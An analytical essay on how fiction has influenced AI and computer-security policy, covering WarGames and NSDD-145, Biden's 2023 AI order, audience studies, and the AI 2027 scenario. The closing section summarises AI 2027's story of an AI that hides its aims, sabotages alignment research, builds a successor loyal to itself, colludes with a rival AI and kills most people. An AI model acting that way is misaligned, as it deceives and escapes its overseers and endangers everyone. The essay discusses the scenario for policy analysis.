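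Lasker and Parkes later asked Ware whether a boy could reach NORAD's computer by telephone. Ware told them that the computer was supposed to be closed, but that some officers left a connection open so they could work from home at weekends. The film therefore brought Reagan a warning from a specialist whose own colleagues had mostly ignored it. Latham could check that warning against what he knew, which is not true of most things in films about computers.

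Officials had already written policy on the subject too. NSA's *NACSI No. 6002*, an instruction on protecting contractors' communications, cites a presidential directive of November 1977 on telecommunications and a policy of April 1982 on satellite links. The White House budget office had issued rules on the security of federal computers in 1978, and the Pentagon had opened a computer security centre at the NSA in 1981. Kaplan therefore goes too far in calling NSDD-145 the first national policy on the vulnerability of computers, although it may well have been the first a president signed.

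The most useful evidence on the film's influence is a routing sheet attached to the CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), an early draft of the directive. A CIA official wrote there on 7 September that a member of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite the 1977 directive. The group first met on 29 August, less than twelve weeks after Reagan's question, and worked from an NSA draft. Neither the sheet nor the draft it is attached to mentions *WarGames*.

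These dates fit the story that Reagan's question started the rewriting, but they also fit a routine revision of a six-year-old policy. The old directive covered telecommunications, and the new draft "significantly" altered its scope by adding computers. That change, which the CIA official singled out, is the best argument for the film's influence. Reagan's question about a hacked computer could have caused it, but so could changes in technology. According to the final directive, the distinction between telecommunications and computing had begun to disappear. Real hackers were also in the news that summer, when the FBI caught a group of young people from Milwaukee who had broken into computers at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory and elsewhere.

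By October, Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) were telling a House committee that the government needed a comprehensive policy, according to a summary of GAO's *Telecommunications Security and Privacy* (1983). GAO had its own reasons, chiefly that agencies were keeping more of their information on computers. Someone would probably have rewritten the 1977 directive within a few years even if Reagan had not seen *WarGames*. The film seems to have made the work more urgent and brought it to the president's attention.

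New America reports that members of Congress also saw clips from the film at hearings on whether to make hacking a crime. In October 1984, Congress passed the first federal law against computer crime. But at a hearing on computer security that September, the American Bar Association presented a survey in which insiders with access to a system were the more likely culprits. The film's story about a teenage stranger made computer crime vivid and drew attention away from employees.

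### Who should set the rules

The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), the public text of NSDD-145, made the director of the NSA the "National Manager" for the security of government communications and computers. He could examine government systems for weaknesses and had authority to approve all security standards, techniques and equipment. The directive covered classified information and "sensitive, but unclassified" information whose loss could harm national security. A cabinet-level steering group supervised the arrangement, and a committee below it wrote the operating policies. Defence and intelligence agencies held 12 of the committee's 22 votes.

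Under the directive, the government could only encourage, advise and assist private firms, and the NSA could not examine another department's facilities unless the head of that department agreed. These powers were narrower than Kaplan suggests when he writes that the directive put the NSA in charge of every computer in the country, including those of businesses and private citizens. Even so, the directive was a large step towards centralised control, and it reversed the approach of the 1978 rules, which had relied mainly on civilian agencies.

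The bureaucracy, rather than anything in *WarGames*, explains quite well why the NSA got this power. Reagan's question went to a former NSA analyst, who became the directive's main author, and the working group started from an NSA draft. The agency also knew more about breaking into computers than anyone else in government.

Other agencies objected. In February 1984 the CIA (1984) complained that the NSA, until then one of ten equal members of a committee, would have "a predominant role". It also wanted the Attorney General to consider whether a military agency could lawfully protect systems outside the government. The CIA was partly protecting its own interests, since it stood to lose research and security work. Some of the text changed. Under the 1983 draft, the NSA's director would have approved the computer security standards issued by the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian body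 in the Commerce Department, but the final version gave that decision to the steering group.

The public argument began after Reagan signed the directive. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) called it a positive step that broadly matched what a House subcommittee had recommended. Many members of Congress were less pleased, and their objections appear in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), a report on the bill that eventually settled the matter. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, complained that the NSA tended to classify everything. Dan Glickman, who introduced the bill, pointed out that the government could avoid public notice and congressional oversight by calling a regulation a national security directive.

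Their fears grew in October 1986, when John Poindexter, the national security adviser, issued a policy that defined "sensitive" information broadly enough to include economic, agricultural and industrial data. Raymond Kammer of the Bureau of Standards told Congress that the definition covered any data that anyone would spend money on. The head of a company that sold access to news and legal databases argued that no "magical transformation" occurs when someone puts an unclassified document into a computer. A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union said citizens would have no way to overturn the NSA's decisions. Poindexter's successor withdrew the policy in March 1987 while negotiating with Congress over the bill.

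The NSA's director, Lieutenant General William Odom, reasonably argued for keeping the work in one place because a civilian programme would duplicate what his agency already did. The Bureau's own witness conceded that the Bureau was unlikely to acquire some of the NSA's skills. But the NSA's skill came from breaking into systems, so it might sometimes have preferred that other people's systems stay weak. Banks were already uneasy because the NSA had said it would stop certifying the encryption standard they used to protect money transfers.

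The U.S. Congress' *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988) became law on 8 January 1988 and made the National Bureau of Standards responsible for the security of civilian systems. Under the bill the House committee approved, the Bureau would set standards for sensitive information in those systems, using the NSA's guidelines where it judged them suitable. It would have no authority over classified systems and certain defence systems. An advisory board would include people from industry and at least one member from the NSA. The president could overrule a standard but could not delegate that power, and had to notify Congress promptly after using it.

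*WarGames* is no help with any of this. Its characters argue about whether a machine or a person should launch missiles, and the film firmly favors a person. A viewer could leave convinced that computers needed protection but have no idea whether the NSA or the Bureau should provide it.

The film's effect on the agenda was also brief. Kaplan writes that the issue disappeared from high-level politics until real intrusions revived it a dozen years later, and that senior officials under President Clinton did not remember the directive. The civilian agency's role lasted longer. The Bureau, renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, was still setting standards when Biden needed them for AI.

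### Biden and the Entity

President Biden relaxed one weekend at Camp David by watching *Dead Reckoning* with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, according to the Associated Press article *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023). The film's villain is the Entity, a rogue AI that sinks a submarine and kills the crew in the opening minutes. Reed told the reporters that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about."

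Reed's remark assumes that Biden was already worried before the film began, and the rest of the report supports this. Biden's science advisers and his cabinet had each devoted two meetings to AI, and he had questioned technology executives and campaigners several times. In June 2023, before the film opened in American cinemas in July, he told a group of advocates at a San Francisco hotel to take as long as they needed. The order also built on voluntary safety commitments from the leading companies.

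Staff also showed Biden fake images of himself and his dog, and he heard software that could imitate a person's voice from a three-second recording. Boak and O'Brien write that the possibility of false images and sounds led him to give priority in the order to labels and watermarks for anything AI produced, and that he wanted to protect older people from scammers who imitate a relative on the telephone. Their report does not connect the film to any particular provision.

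Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president power over industry, to make leading developers share safety test results with the government. It required the standards institute to write safety standards for AI tools before their public release, and the Commerce Department to issue guidance on watermarks. It also covered privacy, civil rights, consumers and workers. Agencies had between 90 and 365 days to carry out their tasks.

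Little of this would have constrained the Entity. It has already escaped its makers, so no company is left to report its test results. The film and the order both deal with voice cloning, which the Entity uses to imitate the hero's friend and send him the wrong way. But a watermark works only if whoever makes the recording includes it, and a machine trying to deceive people would leave it out.

The film is also about who should control a powerful AI, which the order did not address. Governments race to find a key that may let its holder command the Entity, while the hero wants to destroy the machine because he trusts nobody with that much power. Biden's order gave no single body command of advanced AI. Companies kept their models and had to tell the government more about them. If the order's content had come from the film, it would probably have covered capturing a rogue system or switching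 it off.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, so its requirements lasted less than fifteen months. He issued his own order on frontier models in 2026. Congress had settled the computer security dispute by passing a law, which a new president could not revoke alone.

### Drezner's objection

Within days of the Associated Press report, other outlets had turned Reed's anecdote into the explanation for the order. Daniel Drezner, a political scientist, objected. He is not hostile to the idea that fiction affects policy, having written a book on what zombie stories can teach about international relations. But he calls the film's role "modest at best" in *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*, and lists headlines from *People*, *Entertainment Weekly*, *The Times* of London and others that made it sound decisive. According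 to the AV Club's headline, Biden apparently started to take AI seriously after the film. None of these stories added any information about the order to what the Associated Press had reported.

Drezner is right about the headlines. The AV Club's version contradicts the report it came from, since Biden had already been taking AI seriously for months. Drezner also suspects that the faked images and voices affected Biden more than the film did, and that the film mostly affected Reed. He admits this is a guess, but the watermarking provision gives it some support. The evidence doesn't rule out a small effect on the agenda. Biden, already worried, may have come back from Camp David a little more impatient, and that would be hard for Reed or anyone else to measure.

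The Reagan story has also been exaggerated in retelling. MEL Magazine's introduction credits Matthew Broderick with the lack of accidental nuclear wars. The article also states that the committee NSDD-145 called for never came into being, although the House report names Latham as the committee's chairman and lists its members. Still, Reagan did ask a question because of a film, a general had to find the answer, and the answer alarmed people who could act on it. Drezner's objection therefore weakens the claim about Biden much more than the claim that *WarGames* put computer security on Reagan's agenda.

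It also applies to any claim that *WarGames* determined what the directive said. When a film suddenly makes a subject urgent, whoever has a draft ready has the advantage. In 1983 that was the NSA. Biden's staff had spent months hearing from companies, scientists, unions and civil rights groups, and a Politico reporter quoted by Drezner observed that their order had something for nearly every faction. If Vessey had taken Reagan's question to the Bureau of Standards instead of to Latham, the same film might have led to a directive that put civilians in charge.

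## What studies of audiences have found

Researchers can test how fiction affects ordinary audiences by showing a story, a picture or a phrase to some people and not to others, then comparing their answers. They can't test in this way how the film Reagan watched in June 1983 affected him. Only a few researchers have run such experiments with fiction about AI. More often, they ask people which films they watch and what they think of AI, or ask whether films have influenced them. Of these methods, only experiments can show that fiction changed anyone's mind.

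### The "killer robots" experiment

The best-known experiment concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots" to attract attention, and supporters of the weapons accuse them of using Hollywood to scare the public. The accusation matters legally because the Martens Clause in the laws of war appeals to "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers. Campaigners cite opinion polls as evidence of that conscience, as Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*. The polls would be weaker evidence if respondents were reacting to films like *The Terminator* rather than to the weapons themselves.

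Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, published a study in 2018 that they summarised for the website Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and television series they had seen from a list of hits, several of which featured killer robots. Half the sample got the list before the questions about autonomous weapons and the other half afterwards, so only the first half had just been thinking about films when they answered. The researchers also tested whether the words "killer robots" changed people's answers.

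Neither the label nor the early list had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, especially if the list came first, but this happened only among the most committed fans. When respondents explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. They gave moral, philosophical and tactical reasons instead.

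Respondents were randomly chosen to get the list first, so the stronger reaction among fans who did is experimental evidence that the reminder affected them. The fans' greater opposition in general is weaker evidence, because they had chosen to watch the films. There also can't have been many fans in each half of a sample of 1,000.

The reminder was also slight, since respondents only read some film titles. Someone who already pictures the Terminator whenever armed robots come up won't be much affected by seeing its name in a list. The experiment therefore shows that campaigners gain little from alluding to films, but it can't measure the effect of decades of watching them.

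Young and Carpenter concluded that most people fear the weapons themselves. An earlier survey of 1,000 Americans, which Carpenter described in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, supports this conclusion. Of those surveyed, 55% opposed autonomous weapons and 53% backed the campaign for a ban. Opposition was highest among highly educated people, well-informed people and the military, groups that seem unlikely to confuse films with real weapons programmes. Carpenter also found that support for the campaign was the same whether or not the question used its name, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

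Public opinion of autonomous weapons does change depending on what people hear about them. Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, replied to Carpenter in Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that support rises when researchers present the weapons as more necessary. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a later experiment with a large American sample, found that attitudes depend heavily on whether people believe the weapons make more mistakes than systems operated by humans. Citizens can reasonably care about both necessity and error rates without being influenced by a film.

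### Experiments with pictures and stories

A stronger test would show people some of the fiction. A 2021 experiment by James Bingaman and colleagues, described in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022), came closer to this. Participants saw either menacing images of AI, including Skynet and the Marvel villain Ultron, or images of friendly helper robots. They also received a message that presented AI either as social progress or as a Pandora's box of dangers that nobody could contain. Support for AI was highest among those who got the hopeful message with the friendly robots, and lowest among those who got the alarming message with the menacing images. The effects of the images and messages combined, so a picture of Skynet may have more effect in an alarming article than in a cheerful one.

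*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), by Calvert Jones and Celia Paris, reports three experiments on dystopian fiction in general. The fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action but did not lower their political trust. This combination is odd if dystopias are expected to make citizens more watchful. If stories about ruling machines have the same effect, they could make people readier to excuse sabotage without making them more suspicious of the officials who buy the machines. That remains a guess until somebody tests it with a film like *Colossus*.

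### Comparing viewers with non-viewers

Most of the evidence on AI itself is correlational: researchers measure people's viewing and their opinions without changing either. Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, used focus groups and an online survey to find out what Americans knew about AI and whether entertainment was a major influence. They found the public's knowledge "patchy", which makes it plausible that films influence opinion, because people who know little about a technology are less able to judge what they see on screen. But a survey taken at one time can't show that the films came before the opinions.

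A survey could find that science fiction fans like AI more than other people do without showing why. The films may have won them over, an existing love of technology may have led them to the films, or working with computers may have given them a taste for both. Surveying more people would measure the difference more precisely, but all three explanations would still fit.

Brewer and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by surveying 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and again that autumn, when they reached 1,205 of them. Respondents said how often they watched science fiction, followed technology news and talked about new technology. They also said whether they supported developing AI, funding research on it, or banning it, and the researchers turned these answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support).

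Science fiction viewing had no overall relationship with support for AI in March or with how support changed by the autumn. It mattered only in combination with other habits:

- Among people who regularly followed technology news, the predicted autumn score was 2.89 for regular viewers of science fiction and 2.30 for people who didn't watch it. Among people who didn't follow the news, the two groups were almost level.
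- Among regular viewers of science fiction, the predicted score was 1.77 for those who often talked about technology and 2.65 for those who never did. Among people who didn't watch it, talking made little difference.

The same viewing habit therefore went with more support for AI in some people and less in others. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news may have made the friendly robots on screen seem more believable, since 55% of the 114 news stories they sampled presented AI as progress and 33% as a Pandora's box. They suggest that conversation may have dwelt on the frightening robots, which are more fun to talk about. But they didn't record which films people watched or what they said to their friends. Adding the combinations to the model also explained less than one percentage point more of the differences in opinion, and Brewer and colleagues warn against making too much of them.

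Because the researchers interviewed people twice, they could rule out the possibility that an opinion formed in September had caused someone to watch films in March. A hidden factor could still have caused both the viewing and the opinion. The researchers adjusted for age, education, income, party, religious attendance and several other things, but they could adjust only for what they had measured. Someone who loves gadgets might watch *Star Trek* in the spring and warm to AI by the autumn without the series having had any effect.

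### Asking people what influenced them

Bode and colleagues took a more direct approach and asked people whether popular culture had shaped their views. YouGov ran the online survey in December 2022 and January 2023, with 508 people in France, 510 in India, 508 in Japan and 511 in the United States. (The original plan was to compare China, Japan, Russia and the United States, but YouGov could not get legal approval in China or Russia.) Respondents read short descriptions of four kinds of story about AI in war:

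- dominance, in which AI produces better weapons that attack and protect on behalf of the people who made them;
- uprising, in which a malevolent superintelligence overthrows its creators;
- alienation, which asks what it means to be human and whether machines can learn it;
- gratification, in which AI provides friendship, protection or service.

Dominance was the best-known story in all four countries and the one people most often said had influenced their thinking. Uprising came next everywhere except Japan, where 34% said that none of the four had influenced them, compared with 9% in India. When Bode and colleagues asked what the four stories left out, more than a quarter of the Indian respondents named Indian works, mostly films such as *Robot* and *Ra.One*.

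Respondents were then asked whether portrayals of AI weapons in popular culture had influenced their thinking on regulation. In India 57% said yes, as did 51% in the United States and 39% in France, while 51% of Japanese respondents were unsure. When asked to explain how, 42% of Americans, 50% of Indians, 58% of French respondents and 76% of Japanese respondents said they didn't know. Most people who did give a view on regulation wanted it, but didn't mention popular culture. Bode and colleagues concluded that they could make no firm judgement about how far popular culture affects attitudes to regulation.

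People are bad at judging what has influenced them. Asked whether a film influenced them, someone may say yes because the question suggested it, or no because being swayed by a film sounds foolish. Bode and colleagues acknowledge that their questions demanded a lot of introspection. They read the answers for meaning and did not test them statistically. In India, 15% of the explanations were invalid, including some that people had copied from websites and some that an AI had apparently written.

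In their written answers, respondents worried about machines rebelling or malfunctioning, and also about people using AI for bad ends. The fear of misuse was especially strong in the United States, where one respondent wrote, "One powerful person having control of weaponised AI could be very dangerous." Norbert Wiener also feared that people would misuse AI. Bode and colleagues had classed dominance as a hopeful story, but they found little sign that respondents saw it that way. They suggest that the Terminator may be less influential than people assume.

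### Sixty students in Budapest

Surveys give people only a text box and a minute or two, which is too little to find out how they picture the future. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest for 30 to 60 minutes each. The students were aged 19 to 23, and none studied a STEM subject or worked in IT. Thirty gave interviews between October 2021 and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the other thirty between October 2024 and February 2025. Because the two groups were different people, the study can show how students differed between the two periods but not whether any one student's views changed.

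The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots and a very good one, whether or not either was likely. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the student expected to happen. Many earlier studies had mixed what people imagined with what they expected. Researchers need to distinguish the two because a person who describes a robot war in detail may think it certain or absurd.

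Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without prompting, although only 15 said they liked it. Of the eight who said it had not influenced them, seven had also brought it up unprompted. About a third of the students used a title as shorthand and expected the interviewer to fill in the rest. When asked for a bad future, one answered, "Like the Matrix!" Another said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Students like this one had picked up the plot from jokes, memes and other people.

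This is very different from the American survey, in which Brewer and colleagues asked for the first thing that came to mind about AI. Only 11% mentioned science fiction, and far more mentioned robots or computers. The questions probably account for much of the difference, since a student who has to describe the worst future imaginable needs a plot and can take one from a film. People seem to draw on fiction more when they imagine the distant future than when they think about AI in everyday life.

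Students could mention a film without being persuaded by it. Only two considered science fiction highly realistic, and six called it entirely unrealistic. Most of the others thought it contained some truth, greatly exaggerated. Several pointed out that a film needs conflict to attract an audience. One said they had first thought of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner*, but on reflection decided that things would not turn out that way.

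A few students found the films so relentlessly negative that they came to think better of AI, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect. If this reaction is at all common, it would help explain why surveys find so little overall connection between watching science fiction and disliking AI, because the films would make some viewers think worse of AI and others think better of it.

### The imagination gap

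The clearest result in Budapest was that students who had described machine dictatorships and civil war between people and robots became brief and vague when the interviewer asked for a better future. They said healthcare would improve or robots would do the dishes. One imagined a house that obeyed spoken commands, much like the smart homes already on sale. The good futures mostly made present society more convenient, rather than changing all of it as the bad ones did. The only films students named for a hopeful picture were *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*, none of which is fully utopian.

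Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the AI futures imagination gap. In their account, people want a better future but lack templates for one, meaning ready-made plots with characters and turning points that they can borrow and adapt. More than half the students said the bad future was easier to talk about, and they generally put this down to how many stories there are about it. Vicsek and Pinter think the gap matters politically because people who can't describe a future they want will find it hard to argue or work for it.

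The interviews are good evidence that the gap exists among these students, but weaker evidence about its cause. Vicsek and Pinter define the gap as a result of the circulation of dystopian stories, so the term itself assumes an explanation. Bad futures may just be easier to invent. One disaster is enough to ruin a society, but anyone inventing a convincing good one has to explain who does the work, who gets the money and what happens to people who object. Novelists who have spent years on utopias struggle with this, so students with a few minutes would probably struggle too, even if there were no dystopian stories.

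Some details favour the explanation from stories. The students who described good futures fully had found material elsewhere, such as in games, news about AI, or the pleasant opening scenes of films in which things later go wrong. In the later interviews, more students drew on their own use of ChatGPT and similar tools and relied less on films. Many still found it hard to imagine the future, so experience with the technology had not been enough. An experiment could help settle the question by giving half the participants a detailed good future to read and then asking everyone to invent a different one.

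Vicsek and Pinter recommend a method called backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it wants and then works backwards to the steps that would lead there. They cite an earlier exercise in which AI experts produced a fuller vision than the students did, linking AI to justice, nature and well-being. People outside the group might not hear about such a vision, so Vicsek and Pinter want media producers and schools to help spread them. Backcasting also helps raise questions of control. None of the hopeful students quoted in the article says who would own the helpful robots, a question that a group would find hard to avoid if it had to list the steps.

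### Realistic stories and ambitious ones

Vicsek and Pinter contrast their view with that of Chubb and colleagues, who had found an "AI story crisis" and wanted more realistic stories. In the summer of 2020, Chubb and colleagues interviewed 25 scholars about which stories dominated public discussion and which were missing. The scholars complained that people heard about killer robots or miracle cures and very little in between. They wanted a wider range of people to tell stories about ordinary uses of AI, such as on farms and in postal sorting, though one conceded that many of these stories would be boring.

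The study records what experts believed the public was hearing, so it isn't evidence about audiences. Most of the scholars also thought superintelligence belonged in fiction, and one said the same even of human-level AI, so their idea of a realistic story is already out of date. Vicsek and Pinter's request for more ambitious good futures has the advantage of not depending on anyone's forecast being right.

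### Dangers that sound like a plot

The Budapest students accepted that parts of the worst science fiction scenarios might come true, but typically placed them 100 to 200 years away. Vicsek and Pinter call this temporal distancing. Psychological research suggests that people are less motivated to act on threats that seem far away, so a vivid story about a machine takeover could convince its audience of the danger without prompting them to act.

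Vicsek and Pinter worry that these dramatic dangers draw attention away from nearer ones, such as biased algorithms, lost jobs and misinformation. The nearer dangers came up more often in the interviews after ChatGPT. But dividing the risks this way relies on the students' assumption that anything resembling a film is far off. Some students in the later wave had already begun to doubt that assumption, reasoning that if ChatGPT could talk so fluently, more of the fiction might come true. AI has advanced a great deal since the last interview, in February 2025.

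Vicsek and Pinter also note that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because they sound like science fiction. This is probably the more important point for policy. If a researcher warns that a system might resist being switched off, a listener who knows that this happens in the film *Colossus* may feel entitled to dismiss the warning as fiction. Eliezer Yudkowsky has complained about the opposite mistake, treating films as evidence, but in both cases people respond to the film instead of the argument.

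No one knows how often people dismiss a warning about AI because it reminds them of fiction. Vicsek and Pinter inferred that this happens from interviews in which students dismissed scenarios as exaggerated, but they did not measure it. Carpenter's survey is slight evidence against it, because calling the weapons "killer robots" neither reduced nor increased support for the campaign against them. But armed drones already existed, so the subject was hard to dismiss as fantasy. A better test would give people the same warning about an AI system, with and without a reference to a film, and ask how seriously they took it.

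The study is also limited by its sample of sixty students in the capital, who don't represent Hungarians as a whole, let alone older people or those who left school at sixteen. The students had grown up with Hollywood films and did not mention any Hungarian science fiction.

### What people want from AI governance

Recent surveys show much more clearly what people want governments to do. The largest cited here is by Lundgren and Tallberg, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026). In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with quotas for age, gender and education. People in all seven countries strongly supported regulating AI.

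To find out what kind of regulation they wanted, Lundgren and Tallberg used a conjoint experiment. Each person saw two invented proposals side by side and chose one, then repeated this with new pairs, nine in all, covering AI in the workplace, policing and war. The proposals differed in up to three ways:

- whether the aim was to protect people's safety or to promote innovation;
- whether governments or technology firms would write the rules;
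- whether the rules would apply at the national or the international level.

A computer set each proposal's features at random, so if people chose proposals with one feature more often, that feature was the reason. People chose proposals that favored safety 12 percentage points more often than those that favored innovation. They also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but by only about a quarter as much.

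The smaller preferences varied by country. Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference, which weakens the hope that public pressure will push the two leading AI powers into an agreement. Brazilians slightly preferred to let firms write the rules. Respondents with high incomes, good educations and professional or managerial jobs cared less about safety than others, though they still put it ahead of innovation.

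People who saw AI as risky had a stronger preference for safety. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, found something similar in a nationally representative American survey from 2023, in which perceived risk helped to predict support for slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems. Support for such measures was higher among people who trusted the government and lower among those who trusted AI companies. Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between either kind of trust and support for regulation, but they asked only whether AI "requires regulation", which a person can agree with while opposing a ban.

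Fiction could affect these wishes indirectly, by making AI seem more dangerous. For that to happen, films would have to make people more afraid of AI, and that fear would have to change what policies they want. The surveys provide good evidence only for the second step. Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask about films or books. Bode and colleagues asked about both fiction and regulation, but relied on people's own accounts of what had influenced them. No study described here establishes that fiction changes what people want from AI governance, apart from the reaction among devoted fans to Young and Carpenter's list, which concerned one kind of weapon.

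None of the studies tests whether people would rather have centralised or distributed control of advanced AI. The choice between national and international rules doesn't test this, because international rules could mean a single world agency with the power to shut down any model or a treaty that nearly two hundred governments enforce separately. "Government authorities" could likewise mean one powerful ministry or a dozen regulators who can overrule one another.

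An older University of Delaware survey asked Americans whom they trusted to develop and use AI. University researchers ranked highest at 73%, followed by technology companies at 61%, the military at 60% and the federal government at 35%. Majorities trusted three different kinds of institution, but the survey didn't ask whether one of them should be in charge or whether each should be able to check the others.

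It would not be hard to test whether watching *Colossus* changes people's views on concentrating power. Lundgren and Tallberg's proposals could include a fourth feature, whether one body makes the final decision or several can block it. Half the respondents could watch *Colossus* first, while the other half watched a film of the same length without a computer in it. The result is difficult to predict, because a viewer could reasonably conclude either that nobody should have as much power as the computer in the film, or that the president should have kept that power.

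## AI 2027, a story written to inform policy

In April 2025 five writers published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), an account, with dates, of how AI might develop. Its stated goal is to predict the future accurately, whereas *Colossus* and *The Terminator* were made to entertain. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland is a highly ranked forecaster. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material to make it engaging. In one of the story's two endings, an AI kills nearly everyone in 2030, and in the other a small committee controls the most powerful machines on earth.

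### How the writers built the scenario

AI 2027 was written one period at a time, starting with mid-2025, until the story reached an ending. Its writers then scrapped the draft and started again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies, and collected comments from more than 100 people. The first ending was the one they found most plausible. The hopeful branch took several attempts because it had to start from the same bad position.

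"AI 2027" gives dates and quantities that a novelist could leave vague. Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast test scores, revenues and the power consumption of data centres, and published the models behind their main forecasts separately. The most important forecast is of the "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can do, but faster and more cheaply. In the story, one exists in March 2027. The forecast draws on work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measured the longest coding tasks AI can complete by the time a skilled person would need for them. That time doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that.

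If in March 2025 AI could do tasks that take a person one hour, doubling that length every four months would bring it to 64 hours, or about eight working days, by March 2027. The scenario has AI doing tasks that would take a person years, so it has to assume that the doublings keep getting faster, which is much bolder than assuming the existing trend continues.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explained that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. Each added detail makes a story less likely, as Eliezer Yudkowsky had warned, but a vague forecast can hardly turn out wrong, so nobody learns much from it. The title caused some confusion. The writers considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. But Kokotajlo and Lifland explain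 in the notes that the team's medians, the years by which each member thought AGI as likely as not, ranged from 2028 to 2035.

### Who holds power in the two endings

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. By September 2027, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, a model that does AI research better than any person and secretly has aims of its own. Tests suggest it is sabotaging alignment research. A whistleblower leaks this warning to *The New York Times*, Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent is only two months behind.

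In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to be loyal to Agent-4, and Agent-5 wins officials over by giving them better advice than they have ever had. It could try a coup in December 2027, but people might still be able to shut it down, so it waits. China's DeepCent-2 also has hidden aims and recognises what Agent-5 is doing. The two machines talk their governments into an arms race and then a peace deal. Under the deal, both are replaced by a machine they design together, Consensus-1, which serves them rather than America and China, as the public expects. Consensus-1 "has no rival", and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in its way.

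In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. Engineers cut off the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate. After questioning the copies separately and catching them in contradictory lies, they shut Agent-4 down and build a weaker model whose reasoning people can read. To protect the lead over China, the president uses the Defense Production Act to close the AI projects of five competing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's computing power rises from 20% to 50%.

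Power now rests with an enlarged committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. The full committee must approve any change to the document that sets the AI's goals. Members can read one another's conversations with the AI, so nobody can use it to plot in secret. The opposition's presidential candidate argues that Congress should control the AI. The vice president replies that Congress would be too slow, and later wins the election. *AI 2027* leaves open whether the committee later hands its power to elected institutions or keeps it indefinitely.

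### One ruler in both endings

The scenario improves on *Colossus* by showing people lose control gradually, through contracts and good advice, and by including institutions that films tend to leave out, such as a legislature and a safety team that loses an argument. It also addresses Norbert Wiener's fear that people would use obedient machines to rule everyone else, explaining in one passage how an executive could give an AI a secret loyalty and have it build the same loyalty into its successors.

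Yet both branches end with something close to Nick Bostrom's singleton. In the race ending, two rival machines form Consensus-1, much as Colossus and Guardian merge. In the slowdown ending, people appear to be in charge, but they also install a Consensus-1. Its first duty is to enforce a treaty that the American and Chinese AIs have negotiated, and no later order or attempt to retrain it can override this. Even the hopeful ending therefore includes a machine that nobody can correct. The White House knows the treaty's real terms, but DeepCent-2 has lied about them to the Chinese government.

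Most of the world only watches. European leaders call for an AI effort of their own but cannot build one. An open-weight model appears briefly in early 2026 and plays no part in the outcome.

Much of AI 2027's story depends on OpenBrain's dominance. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, gives OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind, which was closer to the real market at the time of publication. More competitors don't necessarily prevent a single ruler, though. In a reader discussion of the follow-up, one commenter describes its Consensus-1 as an "Earth-ruling superintelligence" whose robotic police enforce each AI's share of the resources in space.

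### Options outside both endings

Kokotajlo and colleagues recommend neither of the story's two endings as a plan. In the slowdown ending, diplomats consider a pause, a joint international laboratory, and an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. They choose none of these because each government doubts the other's honesty and doesn't want to look as if it is giving in.

The scenario explains how inspection might work. Each country would register its advanced chips with the other and seal them in tamper-resistant boxes that report what the chips are doing. Either side could still hide a data centre. If both had stopped all development, a hidden site with 5% of the old computing power could continue research at roughly 5% of the old speed, and would slowly gain an advantage. If both were instead developing AI under inspection, the hidden site would fall behind the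 large legal ones. A monitored slowdown may therefore be easier to sustain than a complete halt, although it is harder to check.

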